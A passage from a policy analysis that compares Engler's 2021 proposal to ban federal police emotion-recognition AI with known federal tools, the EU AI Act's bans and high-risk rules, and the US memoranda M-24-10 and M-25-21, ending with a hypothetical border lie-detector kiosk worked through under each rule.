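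This supports Engler's claim that agencies adopt first and write rules later, but it also shows a weakness in his remedy, because an agency cannot enforce a ban on tools it doesn't know its staff have tried. An executive order would also have needed to require agencies to track their use.

The analogy is also limited because an anger score gives an investigator much less to work with than facial recognition, which provides a name worth checking even when the match is uncertain. Demand for anger scores should therefore be weaker.

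### Federal use since 2021

In their letter, the members of Congress asked GAO how the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) were using AI to infer emotions, attitudes and intentions. The table lists the letter's clearest examples and a Pentagon programme. The last column applies Engler's definition of affective computing.

| Tool | Federal customer | What it analyses | Would his ban apply? |
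|---|---|---|---|
| ONYX | Customs and Border Protection, 2019 to 2024 | Online posts | Unclear, because he does not mention text |
| Babel X | FBI and Customs and Border Protection | Online posts | Unclear, for the same reason |
| EyeDetect | A State Department bureau that mainly assists foreign police | Eye movements and pupils | Only if federal officers use it |
| Computer Voice Stress Analyzer | Department of the Interior | Voice | Yes, if the department's police use it |
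| Polygraph Next | The Pentagon's vetting agency, which has requested the money | Readings from the body at a distance | Probably not, because it is for vetting staff |

The letter contains no current example of Justice or DHS using software to read emotion from faces. Its older examples at DHS are the AVATAR field tests and a 2011 trial of a system meant to detect "intent to cause harm". The case closest to what Engler fears is a research project at the US–Mexico border, where the Pentagon's vetting agency was funding a test of whether EyeDetect is useful to law enforcement.

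That agency, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, also has the most ambitious plans. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff* that the agency requested $30.3 million over five years for Polygraph Next, which would score readings taken without attaching anything to the person. Congress had not approved the request by late September 2026. Biometric Update reports that the agency had earlier experimented with EyeDetect.

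Sternstein reports in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026) that when a reporter raised critics' concerns, the agency replied that its polygraph research did not include analysis of facial movements, micro-expressions or voices. The agency did not address models that scan language for "deceptive speech", though its own slides had described them. Engler's ban would not cover staff vetting, but federal police also use polygraphs and could adopt a tool built for the Pentagon.

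Federal agencies' annual inventories of AI uses are only a partial check. DHS disclosed ONYX in its 2024 inventory, which listed 198 uses according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*. DHS (2025) also lists a text sentiment tool that it no longer uses. The Department of Justice (2025) withheld some information from its 2024 inventory as too sensitive for law enforcement reasons.

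FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that DHS was working on more than 200 uses of AI by January 2026, and Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that law enforcement was the most common purpose. Both outlets highlighted facial recognition. However, an inventory that lists no lie detector is weak evidence that an agency has none. The White House budget office's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* exempts the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, national security systems and some research. Other agencies may withhold entries that the law protects from disclosure.

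Two of the four large suppliers Engler named have withdrawn their products. Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would remove emotion inference from its Face service, citing privacy and the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are. IBM closed its Tone Analyzer in 2023. Amazon and Google still offered emotion labels for faces in 2025, although Amazon warned customers that the labels describe how a face looks, not what the person feels. These withdrawals restrict access less than they would have in 2021, because general AI models can now label the emotion in a picture or recording.

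Engler was right that federal interest would persist. But the known federal purchases of tools that analyse faces, eyes and voices are small, and the larger programmes analyse text.

### Testing, rules and human officers

Opponents of a ban can point out that testing has already stopped a bad tool without one. Canada and the United States both tried AVATAR and declined to deploy it. An order that also blocked federal trials would prevent the checkpoint tests an agency would need before it could use Engler's exception.

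*Police Tech*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes the general case against banning police technology. ITIF argues that critics often rely on worst-case speculation and that bans would deny the public substantial benefits. It recommends that the Justice Department run independent tests of tools that may be biased, and that police departments run pilot studies, train officers before they use a tool, and require officers to use it only as its developers intended.

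This approach could deal with much of the evidence on race. Rhue's test needed only 400 photographs and access to the software, so an agency could repeat it before signing a contract and reject any product that failed. The agency could also use a pilot to measure accuracy, which equal error rates would not guarantee.

Advocates of testing can also point out that a ban would leave these judgements to human officers, who misread people as well. From 2007 the Transportation Security Administration deployed officers at US airports to watch for signs of stress, fear and deception and to refer suspicious passengers for extra screening. GAO reported in November 2013 that the agency had spent about $900 million on the programme. GAO also cited research showing that people are poor at spotting lies, and found that referral rates varied widely between airports, which suggests that a passenger's chance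 of being referred depended partly on who was watching.

GAO recommended limiting the programme's funding. In a 2017 follow-up, its auditors examined 178 sources the agency had cited to support its revised list of suspicious behaviours and found that 175 provided no valid evidence. The agency had abolished the specialist posts by then, but some screeners still used the method.

A ban on software alone would leave passengers exposed to this kind of guesswork. A detector as accurate as an officer would be easier to audit, because testers could run it again on the same recordings. But it would also make its mistakes more consistently. Officers in Boston and Denver may disagree about the same nervous passenger, but a product installed at both airports could flag that passenger on every trip.

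The airport programme shows the risk of testing after deployment, though. The agency spent hundreds of millions of dollars before it had good evidence, then kept using the method for years after a damning audit. Rules would need to require agencies to pass an independent test before using a tool on the public. Engler's ban would do that if its exception set a clear standard, and ITIF's approach would come close if the tests were compulsory. The two proposals would still differ over an accurate detector of anger or fear, because a test of accuracy can't show that police are entitled to take the readings.

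## How the proposal compares with the EU AI Act and later US federal rules

The European Union and the US government have both written rules for emotion recognition since Engler published his Brookings commentary, but neither adopted his ban. Engler wanted to stop federal police from inferring emotions and left hiring and college admissions to Congress. The EU did nearly the opposite, banning emotion inference at work and in education while allowing police to use it under conditions. In 2024, the White House budget office listed emotion and deception detection among the uses of AI that require safeguards, but it removed that entry a year later.

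### The EU ban on inferring emotions at work and in education

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines an emotion recognition system as AI meant to identify or infer people's "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) include faces, voices, gait, eye movements, heartbeats and the way a person types in biometric data.

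This definition helps classify three cases that were hard to place under Engler's ban. Fatigue is a physical state, so a border agency could put drowsiness alarms in its own trucks. Sentiment analysis of social media posts falls outside the definition because text is not biometric data. For software that detects fights, the answer depends on what the software infers. The European Commission leaves software that spots raised arms or a fighting stance off its high-risk list for law enforcement. But its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give a police body camera that flags "aggressive posture" as an example of emotion recognition, because the software infers anger to judge whether someone will start a fight. A vendor might be able to move a product from one category to the other by changing the label the product shows the officer.

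Article 5(1)(f) prohibits selling or using AI to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission reads the exceptions narrowly. It takes safety to mean protecting life and health, not preventing theft, and says an employer may not use the technology to look for burnout among staff. The ban also covers job applicants and students seeking admission, the two groups Engler thought only Congress could protect.

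Whether the software is allowed depends on whose emotions it reads. A call centre may track anger in its customers' voices but not in its employees'. A bank may use cameras to detect a customer who seems about to commit a robbery, if it has safeguards and does not track its staff. By the same logic, a police force may analyse a suspect's face during questioning but not an applicant's face during a job interview.

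The European Commission justifies limiting the Act's ban on emotion recognition to work and education by the imbalance of power in those settings. That reasoning applies at least as well to a police interview, since a suspect in custody, unlike an employee, cannot leave. The Commission also says that law enforcement involves "a significant degree of power imbalance". Defenders of the Act could answer that police have a better reason to look for deceit than an employer has to track moods, and that courts supervise what police do. But that reason only justifies software that can detect deceit, and the Act's preamble expresses "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition.

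### Conditions for police and border authorities

Outside work and education, the Act treats emotion recognition as high-risk, so organisations may use it only if they meet duties such as testing, documentation and human oversight. Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, has separate entries for "polygraphs or similar tools" in law enforcement and in border control. According to *Annex I*, a summary of the list by the civil liberties group Statewatch, these entries apply only as far as EU or national law permits the use. The Act itself therefore doesn't authorise police lie detectors, and a member state can still forbid them.

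The European Commission's examples are close to the products Engler had in mind. For police, the Commission lists software that analyses facial micro-expressions during an interrogation and software that tracks a suspect's eyes and pupils. For borders, its *Migration, asylum and border control management* describes a system that analyses a traveller's answers and behaviour at an airport and gives the officer a "supplementary credibility indicator". All of these systems are high-risk even if an officer makes the final decision.

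The high-risk duties address some of Engler's complaints about reliability. A developer must show that the system performs as intended before selling it, and the authority that uses it must assign trained people to oversee it. But the AI Act lets the makers of polygraph-like tools assess their own products without an outside body, whereas Engler's exception would have required independent research. Self-assessment is a weak check, given how much AVATAR's developers changed their accuracy figures.

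The public may also learn little about these systems. Article 50 normally requires anyone who uses an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it, but exempts systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes, subject to safeguards. The Act also puts police and border systems in a non-public part of the EU's register.

One of the Act's bans overlaps with Engler's. Article 5(1)(d) prohibits AI that predicts, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The European Commission applies this to crimes that may be under way as well as to future crimes. A police camera that labelled passers-by as likely offenders from their faces alone could therefore be illegal. The ban does not apply when the software supports an officer's assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime.

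The bans and the high-risk duties also take effect on different dates. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. National authorities have been able to enforce them since August 2025, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of turnover, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

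The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Until then, police and border authorities can use emotion recognition without meeting these duties, although data protection law still applies. EU lawmakers also used the Omnibus to add two bans to Article 5, but they did not ban police emotion recognition. One new ban covers AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent, and the other covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

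### How the EU dropped its ban for police

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, about four months before Engler's commentary. Its draft classified police lie detectors and emotion detectors as high-risk but did not ban them. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes that the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace was added later.

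In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban AI that infers emotions in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education. This would have covered much of what Engler wanted, as well as the employers and schools he had left out. But Parliament's text kept polygraphs and similar tools on the high-risk list. The ban might therefore have stopped the use of a camera to detect anger but allowed a kiosk that computed a deception score from eye movements without inferring an emotion.

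Parliament then had to agree on a text with the Council, which represents national governments and had not proposed a ban on emotion recognition. Their December 2023 deal kept the ban for work and education but dropped it for police and borders. Civil society groups kept pressing for tighter rules on police. In their *Annex Detailed recommendations Joint Statement Regulate Police AI*, they asked that police, migration and national security agencies have the same duty as everyone else to register high-risk uses. They also noted that a proposed ban on automated behavioural detection had strong support in Parliament but did not make the final text.

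In early 2024, Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition?* reported a warning from an anonymous writer who claimed to be an EU civil servant. The writer said the final text left room for police and migration authorities to use systems like iBorderCtrl. The Commission's airport example has since confirmed that reading, though an authority would still need a legal basis to use such a system.

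### US federal rules from 2024 to 2025

In March 2024 Shalanda Young, director of the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It listed "detecting or measuring emotions, thought, impairment, or deception in humans" among the uses that agencies should presume to affect people's rights (Young 2024). The listing covered roughly the same inferences as Engler's ban and applied well beyond law enforcement. Because it included impairment, it probably covered fatigue monitoring too.

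M-24-10 did not ban any of these uses. From 1 December 2024, agencies had to meet a set of minimum practices for AI that affected rights:

- assess the system's risks and test it in realistic conditions
- have someone who did not develop it review the results
- check whether it performed worse for some demographic groups, and stop using it if they could not deal with a risk of unlawful discrimination
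- tell people when it contributed to a decision against them
- offer a human alternative where practicable, except in criminal investigations

An agency's chief AI officer could waive individual requirements. Neither Engler's exception nor the memorandum set a maximum error rate, but the memorandum required evidence from outside the laboratory.

A stricter rule followed in October 2024 for national security systems, the government systems used for intelligence, military and similar work. The Executive Office of the President's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) prohibits agencies from using AI to infer a person's emotional state, except for "a lawful and justified reason". Its example of such a reason is supporting the health of government staff who consent. The exception's wording is broader than that example, and an agency could argue that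 questioning a suspected terrorist is lawful and justified.

The framework's prohibition also does not cover deception detection. Agencies had to treat deception detection as "high-impact" in some circumstances, but only because the framework referred to M-24-10 for its list of sensitive uses. It is unclear what that reference means now that the budget office has withdrawn M-24-10.

Engler later worked on AI policy in the White House, but that alone doesn't show that his commentary led to either document. Both covered a wide range of AI uses, and advocacy groups had been asking for limits on emotion recognition since 2018.

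President Donald Trump revoked the executive order behind M-24-10 on his first day back in office in January 2025. On 3 April the budget office replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new list of uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact drops the entry on emotions and deception. It still includes risk assessments of individuals by law enforcement, the identification of criminal suspects, and risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter the country.

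Most police uses of a lie detector would probably still fall under one of these headings. A tool that judged whether a witness was telling the truth might not, because the officer would be neither assessing a risk nor identifying a suspect. The agency would then have to apply the general definition of high-impact AI, which covers AI used as a "principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect matters such as civil liberties or privacy.

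M-25-21 keeps the requirements for testing before deployment, impact assessments, human oversight and appeals. It drops the opt-out and the explicit duty to compare performance across demographic groups. Losing the demographic comparison matters more for emotion recognition, because audits by Rhue and by Khan and Stinson found that commercial and academic systems gave different results for faces of different races. An agency could pass the remaining tests on a good average score without discovering a racial gap.

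The national security framework may still be in force. M-25-21 withdrew only M-24-10 and does not apply to national security systems. As of April 2026, AGORA, a public database of AI policies, still listed the framework as enacted. The listing doesn't show that agencies are following the framework, and the president could withdraw it at any time.

### The rules side by side

The table compares Engler's proposal with the rules that followed.

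| Rule | Who must comply | Inferences covered | Settings | Main exceptions | Legal durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engler's proposal, 2021 | Federal law enforcement agencies | Emotion, deceit, criminal intent | Federal law enforcement | Tools that independent research has validated | A later president could revoke it |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(f) | Sellers and users of AI in the EU | Emotions inferred from biometric data | Work and education | Medical and safety reasons | Only new EU legislation can change it |
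| AI Act, high-risk rules | Developers and users of AI in the EU | Emotions, intentions and deceit | Police, borders and most other settings | Systems used only for national security | The Commission can amend the list of high-risk uses under set conditions; new legislation has already delayed the duties |
| M-24-10, 2024 | Federal agencies | Emotion, thought, impairment, deceit | All agency work except national security systems | Waivers; no opt-out in criminal investigations | The budget office replaced it after a year |
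| National security framework, 2024 | Agencies that use national security systems | Emotional state | National security systems | "A lawful and justified reason" | A president can withdraw it |
| M-25-21, 2025 | Federal agencies | No specific entry; depends on the decision | All agency work except national security systems | Pilots and waivers | The budget office can replace it |

The EU AI Act is much broader in one respect, because it applies to every police force in the member states and to the companies that supply them. Engler's proposal would not bind state or local police, and the later US federal rules do not either.

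The executive order Engler proposed could have been short-lived. The minimum practices in M-24-10 applied for only four months before the budget office replaced them, and a ban by executive order could have disappeared just as quickly, although M-25-21 shows that a new administration may keep much of what it inherits. Legislation lasts longer, but its mistakes are also harder to correct. If the EU was wrong to allow police lie detectors, both Parliament and the Council will have to agree to change the law.

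### One border kiosk under each rule

Suppose a border agency wants to install a kiosk like AVATAR that would give an officer a deception score for each traveller. Travellers with high scores would have to answer more questions.

Under Engler's proposed order, US Customs and Border Protection could not use the kiosk until independent research showed that it worked and the president then granted an exception.

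An EU border agency could install the kiosk if EU or national law allowed it. From December 2027, the kiosk would be high-risk under the Annex III entry for border lie detectors, even if an officer made the final decision. If it also inferred emotions or intentions, the agency would normally have to tell travellers, but might be exempt if the law permitted using the kiosk to detect smuggling. The label on the score could matter even more, because a kiosk that rated travellers as "likely smugglers" instead of "likely to be lying", using the same recordings and no other evidence, might be illegal under the ban on crime prediction.

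M-24-10 would have allowed the kiosk too, but the agency would have had to test it in realistic conditions and compare its errors across demographic groups. AVATAR's field tests in Arizona could not have met that standard because nobody knew which travellers had lied. Travellers might also have had the right to ask for a human interviewer instead.

The national security framework would apply only if the kiosk were part of a national security system. Even then, whether its prohibition applied would depend on how the software worked. If the software inferred fear and treated it as a sign of lying, the agency would need a "lawful and justified reason". If it inferred deceit directly from eye movements, the prohibition might not apply, though the traveller would see no difference. In either case, the framework would bar the kiosk from making the final decision on whether to admit someone.

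Under M-25-21, the agency would have to presume that the kiosk was high-impact if its score was a principal basis for assessing foreign travellers. The agency could argue that the score only prompted more questions and that the officer's own judgement was the real basis for any decision. That argument would be weaker under the EU's rules, because the Commission's example of a high-risk border system only supplements an officer's judgement. For now, the American agency has more AI-specific duties, since M-25-21 gave agencies until April 2026 to comply and the EU's high-risk duties do not apply for another year.

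The American agency could also start with a pilot. M-25-21 exempts pilots from the minimum practices if they are small and short, the agency's chief AI officer approves them, and participation is voluntary where possible. The agency must still apply those practices where practicable. A repeat of the Arizona tests, with volunteers and a fixed end date, would probably qualify. It could provide the evidence that the earlier tests lacked, but only if the agency found a way to establish which travellers were lying.
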